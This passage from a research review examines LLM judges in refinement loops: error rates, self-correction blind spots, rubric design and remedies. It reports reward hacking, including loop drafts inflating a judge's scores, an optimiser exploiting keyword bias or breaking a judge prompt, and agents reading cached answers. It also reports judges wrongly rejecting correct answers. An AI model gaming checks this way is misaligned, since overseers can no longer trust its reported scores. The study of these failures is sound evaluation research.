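| Instruction to revise, with no critique | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, revisions after the blind judge's critiques fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331 as unmet (false negatives), and the generator broke the rest while editing something else. So a judge without the evidence flags faults that don't exist as well as missing real ones, and in this loop the false flags led to most of the broken constraints. Over three rounds on a smaller set of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68%.

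A judge that can't see the task is an extreme case, but in a later test the judge saw the user's request with only the constraints removed, as if they were in a hidden system prompt, and one round still lowered the score by 8 points. The HaluEval result is weaker evidence. The blind judge's critiques lowered the score by 3.7 points, but a bare instruction to revise lowered it by 3.0, so most of the drop may have come from rewriting itself. On GSM8K, the drop with the blind judge could have been due to chance.

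A judge needs the evidence and must also be able to use it. Giving Gemini the evidence produced a clear gain only on IFEval, where it barely beat the bare instruction to revise. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better as an informed judge, with gains of 7, 16 and 6 points on the three tasks.

A stronger judge did not make up for missing evidence. On 1,100 claims, each with a source document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. With the document, the judge rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. The balanced accuracies imply that it also accepted fewer unsupported claims, about 28% instead of about 42%.

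A judge can find most errors from a small part of the source. In a separate test on answers written from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. It found nearly as many errors as it did with the whole source (recall of 0.908 against 0.927), but raised slightly more false complaints.

### Mistakes that the judge shares with the generator

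Even with all the evidence, a model may fail to see a mistake because the mistake is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two explanations, that the model lacks the knowledge to correct the error and that it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Tsui inserted the same error either into the model's own reply or into the user's message and let the model continue. The difference is the "blind spot":

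blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. A drop from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Blind spots appeared even on trivial questions such as 1 + 1. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. But every test item contained an error, so this figure doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

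A refinement loop usually avoids this problem because it gives the judge the answer as text to review, but asking the generator to check its work within the same reply does not. Presenting the answer in a fresh context, as someone else's work, solves only part of the problem and seems to leave most of a model's real mistakes uncorrected. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and showed them back as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have noticed other errors without fixing them, so these figures are a lower limit on detection.

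Newer models can do much better. In Tanveer's test, Gemini caught most of its own wrong answers. But there is also some evidence that judges favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own, with or without a reference answer. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors when judging its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs. Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to find, so this result isn't clear evidence that models have particular trouble spotting their own mistakes.

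### Revising to please the judge

In a loop, the generator receives the judge's feedback and can produce more of what the judge rates well. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 23 college application essays. One model acted as both editor and judge for five rounds, and people scored every version with the same rubric. No person saw more than one version from the same run.

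With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which received one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores that stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore came from the loop and not just from how GPT-3.5 scores essays. Both the judge's scores and the human scores rose steadily for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising or fell.

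The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when the editor and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but it wasn't statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores of its later versions rose. Essays have no agreed right answer, so the inflated scores aren't strictly false positives. But a refinement loop that accepts an essay once it scores 8 would eventually accept one that readers like no better than the previous draft.

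Wahi saw the same drift in commercial systems, at the level of an agent's instructions. An optimising program rewrote the instructions and kept the versions that scored best. One judge compared the agent's explanations of contract problems with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. As a result, the optimiser settled on instructions that made the agent begin each explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.

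Some exploits didn't depend on the judge's preferences. One optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, so the surrounding program filled in a score of 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the broken prompt. In another test, agents with file access found the cached answers and scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68.1% without that access.

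These optimisers searched across many test cases for instructions that scored well, which gives more chances to exploit a judge's errors than rewriting one answer five times. An ordinary refinement loop will probably show an effect in the same direction, but not of the same size. A builder can check for it by having a person, or a judge that hasn't seen the loop's history, score the first and last drafts of a sample of answers. If the loop's own judge reports a much larger gain than the outside scorer, the drafts are changing mainly in ways that raise that judge's scores.

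### Right answers reached by invalid steps

Whether a judge has made a false positive also depends on what counts as correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that end in the right answer after invalid reasoning. In their main example, a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the right pair without deriving it (a "miracle step"), checks it for n = 1 and declares it the only solution.

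Annotators found 131 flaws of six kinds in solutions that reached the right answer. The solutions came from Qwen3-4B, a small model, after training that rewarded only the final answer. The most common flaw, found 34 times, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 21 were miracle steps, where the solution jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation. Other flaws included generalising from a few examples and cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct only by coincidence. The model could often guess the final answer to a miracle-step problem without any working, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised some of the answers.

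Stronger models still did this, but less often. The next table uses 32 problems where every correct answer from Qwen3-4B relied on invalid reasoning.

| Generator | Right final answers (of 32) | Right answers with invalid reasoning | Right answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 13 |

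A judge that compared only final answers with the answer key, and did so without error, would have a false positive rate (FPR) of zero if a correct final answer were enough. If the reasoning also had to be valid, the same decisions would give an FPR of 63% for o4-mini (12 of 19 wrong solutions accepted) and 57% for GPT-5 (4 of 7). The rates would be lower on an ordinary problem set, because these problems were chosen to elicit correct answers with invalid reasoning.

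The stricter definition also changes the count of false negatives. Fifteen of the 131 flaws had no effect on the result, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. Rejecting such a solution is a false negative if only the final number matters, but it is correct if the reasoning matters too. A builder who only wants a number for a spreadsheet can measure the judge's errors against the answer key, but someone who will reuse the derivation or act on each step of a plan needs the stricter definition.

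Criteria written for the particular problem helped more than general warnings about bad reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge using such criteria detected invalid reasoning with an F1 of 0.693, against 0.549 for a model of the same size given only a list of the six flaws. Still, 17.6% of the solutions the first judge scored 10 out of 10 were flawed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a model rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The method found every known error in about as many Hard2Verify proofs as the baseline did, and in more items than the baseline on a second benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench.

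### What the remedies cost in false negatives

Giving the judge a correct reference answer greatly reduces wrong acceptances when a question has only one right answer, but it can increase errors in other cases. The next table converts results from Kumar and colleagues into false positive and false negative rates. The first three rows cover individual sentences in news summaries, and the last two cover answers to factual questions.

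| What the judge sees besides the text it checks | Wrong items accepted (FPR) | Right items rejected (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: nothing | 7% | 80% |
| Summaries: the news article | 16% | 31% |
| Summaries: the article and a reference summary | 7% | 70% |
| Questions: the supporting text | 15% | 15% |
| Questions: the reference answer instead | 12% | 4% |

Giving the judge a reference summary reduces false positives but more than doubles false negatives. The summary covers only some of the article's facts, so the judge rejects true sentences that the summary leaves out. Factual questions with one answer don't have this problem.

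The reference also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references reduced both false positives and false negatives, and that references written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well after people had checked them. Subtly wrong references made judges reject correct answers and were worse than no reference. Such mistakes are easy to miss, since 15 of the older benchmark's 40 references were wrong or inconsistent.

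Making the judge solve the problem first gives it a reference answer that no one has checked. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers this way, its agreement with experts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. When it graded answers one at a time, as a refinement loop does, the changes were small and within the margin of error. The method therefore helps least where false positives are most likely, and a judge's own wrong solution can lead it to reject a right answer.

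An executable check is much more reliable than an LLM judge where one exists. Replacing GPT-4 with VAL raised the number of solved planning problems from 55 to 88 and produced no false negatives, since VAL accepts every valid plan. Few tasks have a check that exact. Wahi recommends accepting an answer only if it passes the mechanical check and the judge also approves it.

Requiring an answer to pass a set of tests as well as the judge lowers the false positive rate (FPR) and raises the false negative rate (FNR). For example, if the judge has an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 5%, the tests have an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, and their errors are independent, together they accept 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of wrong answers and reject 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of right ones. The gain will be smaller if the judge and the tests miss the same errors, as they may when the same model writes the tests and judges the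 answers.

Rigid checks also produce false negatives. One of Wahi's checks compared a quoted contract passage with a reference passage and required at least half of the words found in either to appear in both. It rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording. Another program crashed when it received correct findings as a list instead of in the format it expected, and it scored them as failures. It is safer to base the final decision on whether an answer meets the user's requirements, such as whether the code runs, than on whether it resembles a sample.

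The evidence for using a judge from another model family is mixed. In the TikZ study, when the judge saw both code and images, replacing Qwen with Gemini as the judge of Qwen's edits raised the share of accepted edits that were perfect from 28% to 69%. The false negative rate rose only from 10% to 14%. But Gemini was also the stronger model. In Tanveer's test, the outside judge gpt-oss-20b accepted more wrong answers than Gemini did when judging its own answers, though partly because of unreadable reviews. A judge from a different family may help with shared mistakes, but the judge's ability to solve the task seems to matter more.

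Letting the judge reason for longer is worth trying before switching models. On Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its combined score for catching wrong steps and accepting right ones from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgments made almost no difference.

The second way to reduce wrong acceptances is to ask for the critique before the score. This change raised the exact agreement of Wahi's code-quality judge with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rounds of rewriting the rubric had failed to improve it. But the gain was only 5 codebases out of 54 in a single run, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The change takes almost no effort, but this result gives little reason to expect it to make a lenient judge strict.

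## Why judges reject right answers, and what reduces it

Besides remedies for wrong acceptances, false negatives come from prompts that push the judge to find something wrong, thresholds that pass only a perfect score, and rubrics that treat matters of taste as faults. The harm depends on whether the generator ignores the complaint, rewords the answer or replaces it with a wrong one.

### Asking for faults produces them

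Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five judges more than 700 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked whether each program met the task's requirement. The judges couldn't run the code. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, and a longer one also asked for an explanation. The fullest prompt told the judge to explain any "no" answer and then supply a corrected program. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected (its FNR).

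| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
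| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Every judge rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt than under the shortest. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. When Jin and Chen used the fullest prompt again to test a remedy, Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%, which removes Gemini's increase on that dataset. This variation between runs is too small to explain the increases for GPT-4o and Llama. Jin and Chen also accept that some task descriptions are ambiguous, so a few of the rejections may be defensible. Ambiguity could raise all the rates, but it doesn't explain why the judges rejected the same programs more often under a longer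 prompt.

The fullest prompt asks for the yes or no before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't have led the judges to reject the answer. More likely, a prompt that asks for both faults and repairs implies that something needs repair. Jin and Chen didn't test asking for a critique before the score, so their result isn't evidence against that order.

Most of the complaints were false claims about what the program did. In 48.2% of 4,190 wrongful rejections, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. It added a requirement that wasn't in the task in 14.1%, claimed a boundary mistake, such as < in place of ≤, in 13.2%, and misread the task in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, whereas the JETTS judge had faulted the correct answer −24/25 for its extra steps. The prompt may account for some of this contrast,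 since the judge is asked only whether the code satisfies the requirement and is told to ignore indentation and missing type hints.

The judges' verdicts sometimes contradicted their explanations. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected a program that it defended in its explanation. Gemini mostly did the reverse, accepting a program despite alleging a defect in it in 88% of its 147 contradictions. A gate based on the verdict would treat such a review differently from one based on faults reported in the critique, so a contradiction is a good reason to run the judge again.

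Training can create the same pressure as a prompt. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 and trained to point out errors in answers. Most of its training data was code into which contractors had inserted bugs, so it had little practice with answers that had no errors. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. To get longer critiques, the researchers made the model quote another passage from the answer and comment on it, then used a scoring model to choose among the results. They could adjust one setting to trade missed bugs against invented ones, but they didn't know which balance was best.

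They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6% of such answers that poorly, so CriticGPT did find real faults. But if a refinement loop had acted on every complaint, about three-quarters of its rewrites would have been for a minor fault or none at all.

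Some builders tell the judge to act as a hostile reviewer. This would probably increase false negatives further, although neither study compares a hostile judge with a neutral one.

### When only perfection passes

A judge can describe an answer accurately and still cause a false negative if only a perfect score is accepted. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes, scores and revises mathematical proofs. A proof scores 1 if every step is correct and clearly shown, 0.5 if it is generally correct but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has fatal errors. The loop continues until the model gives its own proof a 1 or runs out of attempts, so a proof that skips a routine detail is sent back for revision, as a false proof would be.

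This gate is reasonable for olympiad proofs, where a gap can lose marks. If a builder copies it to a task where only the answer matters, it will reject correct answers because of remarks about presentation.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem if the score mixes correctness with taste. Suppose a rubric gives up to five points for correctness and five for clarity. A correct but clumsy answer might get 5 + 3 = 8, and a polished answer with a wrong step might get 3 + 5 = 8. No threshold can accept the first and reject the second, so the gate needs a separate score for correctness.

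Each additional criterion that an answer must pass gives the judge another chance to reject a sound answer. If the judge wrongly fails sound answers 3% of the time on each of ten criteria, and these errors are independent, requiring a pass on all ten will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of sound answers.

### What the generator does with a false complaint

After a false rejection, the generator may return the same answer, as Gemini usually did in Tanveer's test. It may also change only the wording, which leaves the answer right but uses up a round and gives the judge new text to criticise. The serious harm occurs when it replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

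In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly generators resist correct feedback. They gave Llama and Claude 3.7 models up to ten attempts at each question from nine tasks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, wrote feedback without revealing it. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% short of that level.

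Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved on four of the datasets. Resistance to clear, accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the dataset and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had ruled out. The researchers found no link between this resistance and the model's confidence or its familiarity with the subject.

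The experiment includes no criticism of right answers, so it doesn't show whether the same resistance protects them from false criticism. Tanveer's result suggests that it might. If so, a generator that follows criticism more readily would correct more wrong answers but also spoil more right ones.

One remedy in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was to have the model write 25 new answers and discard any final answer it had already given. This raised accuracy, and it was safe because their loop continued only when the previous answer was known to be wrong. In an ordinary refinement loop, where the judge makes mistakes, the same rule would exclude a right answer after one false rejection. If the question has only one right answer, every later attempt would then be wrong.

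### How often right answers turn wrong

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its previous answer and then improve it, without any outside information. After two rounds on GSM8K, 8.8% of all answers had changed from right to wrong and 7.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, 39.8% changed from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

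Newer models change fewer right answers to wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark of self-correction methods. They tested two of the methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) checks the answer using only the model's own knowledge, while RARR looks up evidence. The datasets were GPQA (graduate-level science), AQUA (which the benchmark uses for mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts).

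The table puts these results on a common scale, as a share of the answers that were right at the start.

| Study | Model and task | Outside information | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | None | 53% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | None | 12% |
| Tie and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three datasets (CoVe) | None | 7.5% |
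| Tanveer | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judging itself, olympiad problems | None | 6% |
| Tie and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three datasets (RARR) | Retrieved evidence | 4.5% |

These shares include right answers that the model left unchanged, so they are lower than the damage rate, which covers only answers that the generator rewrote.

When most answers are already right, making even a small share of them wrong can cancel the benefit of correction. On HotpotQA, CoVe corrected 52.1% of Claude's wrong answers but made 6.7% of its right answers wrong. Claude's usual accuracy on that dataset was 88%, so about six answers per 100 questions would be corrected and about six made wrong. On GPQA, where its accuracy was 32%, the same calculation gives about 21 corrected and 3 made wrong.

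RARR spoiled fewer right answers than CoVe, but the two methods differ in more than their access to evidence. CorrectBench offers a closer comparison because it tested two versions of Reflexion, one with outside tools and one without. Averaged over the models tested, the version without tools lowered accuracy on five of six datasets, including by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 11.2 on HotpotQA. The version with tools raised accuracy on all six, including by 3.4 points on GSM8K and 7.2 on HotpotQA.

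Outside information doesn't explain every disagreement, because *Self-Refine* used none and still gained on all six datasets. Some of that gain may have little to do with correcting mistakes. On GSM8K, *Self-Refine* added 5.3 points, but asking the model to reason step by step added 5.5. *Self-Refine*'s largest gain, 22.1 points, was on GPQA, where the models averaged 18.6% before correction. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA's usual four-option questions, so part of the gain may come from fixing answers that were in the wrong format.

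The form of the answer matters too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that reviewed their own answers for five rounds, with no outside information and no judge to stop them. Each question had an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. On TinyTruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81% to 68% on open-ended answers when given a basic prompt, with most of the drop in the first round. On the multiple-choice versions, it rose from 61% to 64%.

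Gemini 2.0 Flash held up better, rising from 81% to 84% on open-ended answers and ending where it began, at 87%, on multiple choice. Across the models, open-ended answers changed more often than multiple-choice ones, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and harmful changes became more common in later rounds. Some of these changes may come from the grading, because another model graded the open-ended answers. Even so, builders whose generators write free text have more reason to worry about false negatives than the multiple-choice results suggest.

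*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separated the ability to detect an error from the abilities to locate and correct it. It tested three models, without outside information, on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its own wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1%, yet they corrected similar shares when asked to check their work (26.8% and 29.1%).

Li tested only wrong answers, so the study can't show how often the models would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model that called every answer wrong would detect 100% of errors, and GPT-3.5's high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call answers wrong. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 67.9% of the answers and Claude 60.8%, but these results also cover only answers that started out wrong.

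Li's results show how much harm a bad critique can do. When the models were also given their own guess at where the error was, GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of 168 wrong answers instead of 45, and Claude corrected 19 of 148 instead of 43. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few cases to show an effect either way.

Outside feedback helps a model revise an answer when the fault is real. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a description of a known problem. On answers with deliberately introduced faults, a large generator fixed 95.6% with the feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small one fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. The weaker generator gained more from true criticism, but the comparison doesn't test how either generator handles false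 criticism.

### How MagicSchool reduced needless flags

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, reduced needless flags from 21 judges. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The judges monitor the product, and a flagged output goes to an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product. No generator rewrites the output. The paper calls a needless flag a "false positive", but in this report it is a false negative.

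Before the changes, a second model reviewed 140,000 flags from six months of monitoring and failed to confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. An investigation attributed the drop to the change in the judge rather than to worse outputs.

The company made three changes:

- **Repeated runs:** Most judges now run several times, up to a maximum of five, and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. The process stops at the first pass, so most sound outputs need only about one call.
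- **A model for each judge:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgments of tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles most structural and mathematical checks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one judge.
- **Softer rubrics:** Depending on the judge, the new rubric passes an output if the violation is debatable, passes it unless the failure dominates the response, or considers the whole response instead of failing it for any one item on a list.

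The rubric for excessive praise is an example of these edits. The old version failed a reply that contained three phrases of praise close together, even if it also gave the student specific corrections. The new version fails a reply only if the judge can quote the problem, the problem is clear on a careful first reading, praise dominates the reply, and the reply fits one of four listed patterns. The repeated-praise pattern now requires at least five phrases of praise, and the praise must visibly displace educational content. If the judge has to search sentence by sentence to reach five, the reply passes.

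Rohlfs and colleagues tested the judges on 2,482 replies, most of them acceptable, to difficult prompts. They also wrote 570 replies with severe, unmistakable failures to check that the more lenient judges still caught such failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 replies | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that identified a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Needless flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
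| Replies with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Planted severe failures caught, by judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for every judge |

Needless flags fell by 99%. The judges also caught more real failures, perhaps because the team had added stricter wording for priority failures to nine of the rubrics. The first column also shows how errors accumulate across criteria. The average judge flagged fewer than 8% of replies, but 84% of replies had at least one flag. A refinement loop that required all 21 judges to pass an answer would have needlessly sent back nearly all of those replies.

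These results have several limitations. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 replies it used to evaluate them. It checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but checked the later ones entirely by hand. The planted failures were deliberately obvious, and some judges had as few as 12, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the judges would catch subtle mistakes.

The team also made the three changes at the same time, so it is hard to credit any one of them. In an early test of three judges, requiring three failed runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40%. Those judges flagged less than 2% of replies to begin with, so if errors had been independent across runs, almost all the needless flags would have disappeared. Most needless flags must therefore have recurred on every run. The rubric edits appear, from the team's records, to have produced most of the improvement, and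 five of the judges improved or held steady while still running only once.

The most useful lesson for a refinement loop is to write rubrics that fail an answer only for a clear fault. The rule that a failure must dominate the response doesn't suit tasks where correctness matters, because one wrong line can make an otherwise sound calculation wrong.

Rerunning the judge after a rejection is easy to add to a loop, but it gives wrong answers another chance to pass. Suppose a judge has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%. If three independent runs must all reject an answer, the FNR falls to 0.2³ = 0.8%, but the FPR rises to 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. That is a good tradeoff for MagicSchool, where real failures are rare and analysts' time is scarce, but a worse one for a loop in which many first drafts are wrong.

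The method also failed on five other judges, which checked whether a reply had followed all its instructions. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test replies. A judge in a refinement loop often has this broad task. Rohlfs and colleagues recommend choosing the instructions that matter most and writing a separate judge for each.

### Checking whether the named fault is real

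A loop can check the judge's specific complaint instead of repeating the whole judgment. Shao and colleagues added such a check while training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, the part that judges proofs. At first, they rewarded the verifier only for giving the same score as a human expert, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score but inventing the fault. They then trained a second model to check whether the named faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating.

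The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The guidance therefore improved, but the result doesn't show that the verifier rejected fewer correct proofs. The second model also supplied the ratings, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

Shao and colleagues later used the check in a way that could overturn a rejection. To label new proofs for training, they ran the verifier several times on each proof, then used the check to review every critique that reported a fault, counting only critiques that most reviews confirmed. If enough confirmed critiques gave a proof the same lowest score, it received that score. If no run produced a confirmed fault, they labelled the proof correct. They dropped unclear cases or sent them to human experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds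 of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

A refinement loop could use the same idea by giving a second judge the question, the answer and the complaint, and asking whether the fault is real and serious enough to reject the answer. Shao and colleagues found that reviewing a named fault is easier than finding one. Suppose the first judge again has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, and the second check dismisses 80% of false complaints and 10% of true ones. The FNR falls to 4% and the FPR rises to 19%. The second check helps only if it can tell true complaints from false ones, and a model that shares the first judge's misunderstanding may confirm a false complaint.

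*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar check to grade judges of mathematical proofs. It compares the faults a judge names with those experts found and counts any the judge invented, so a judge that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason doesn't get full credit.

When the answer is code, running it can do some of the checking. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They changed the rejection to an acceptance if both programs passed and behaved the same way, since the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passed and the fix failed, since following the judge would have broken working code. If only the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the judge could try again up to twice.

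Averaged over the five judges, this filter reduced the FNR from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The FPR generally rose by less than 3 percentage points. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a builder usually won't have for a new task. A builder who did have them could run them directly instead of using a judge. The improvement would probably be smaller with only model-written tests.

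### A critique that separates errors from suggestions

These results suggest a critique format with separate places for errors that block acceptance and remarks that don't.

| Part of the critique | What the judge writes | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking errors | The exact step that fails, the requirement it breaks, and evidence such as a recalculated value or an input that produces the wrong output | Rejects the answer if at least one error survives a check |
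| Optional remarks | Comments on style, length or other methods, and risks that the judge can't confirm | Saves them in the log without sending them to the generator |

The prompt should say that either part may be empty. If the fault is an omission, the judge can quote the requirement the answer doesn't meet. The program can confirm that a quoted step appears in the answer, and a second judge or a test can check the evidence. The optional remarks stay in the log so they can't prompt a rewrite.

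No one appears to have tested this whole format in a refinement loop. Jin and Chen recommend separating possible risks from confirmed violations and asking for a concrete counterexample, but they tested neither. MagicSchool's rubric for excessive praise requires a problem that can be quoted, but the company didn't measure the effect of that requirement alone. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage and still invented bugs at a rate McAleese and colleagues call high, so quotations alone don't prevent invented problems.

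Separating the two kinds of comment should help most when a judge rejects answers over taste, as the JETTS judge did. It would do less for the code reviewers, whose most common false complaint was that the logic was wrong, because they would list that as a blocking error. If the judge must also name an input on which the program fails, the loop can check the complaint by running the program on that input before any rewrite.

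## Measuring both error rates before trusting the judge

A builder should measure both error rates before relying on a judge, and again after changing its prompt or threshold. Published rates are a poor substitute because a judge's errors vary with the task, as they did in JETTS, and can vary between generators answering the same questions. Measuring them requires at least a few hundred labelled answers from the builder's own loop.

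### Which answers to label, and who should label them

The sample should consist of answers that the judge evaluated in the loop. It should cover every round and record each answer's round number. Sampling only final answers overstates the false positive rate, as it did in GPT-4's block-stacking loop.

Testing the judge only on first drafts is also misleading, because acceptances become less trustworthy as attempts add up. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a related setting, where a model retries the same mathematics problem instead of rewriting its answer. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found that 28% were wrong when two attempts were enough to get an acceptance, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. These are shares of accepted answers, not false positive rates, and they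 would rise even if the verifier's FPR stayed the same, because most attempts are usually wrong on a problem that needs many.

The labels have to come from something other than the judge, and preferably not from another language model. Rao and colleagues also had two models recheck the accepted answers. In the group where experts found 49% wrong, one model marked 24% as wrong and the other 13%. A builder who used either model as the standard would have missed at least half of the false positives.

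An answer key, tests that the judge hasn't seen, or a person who doesn't know the verdict would be a better source of labels. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, suggests saving time by having a model draft each label and its reasons for an expert to correct. That is risky here because an expert who first reads a fluent argument for a wrong answer may accept it too. The guide also suggests having a second expert check a small part of the first one's work and, if the two disagree, fixing the rubric before labelling more. This check is worth copying because it takes little work.

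### A worked example with 200 answers

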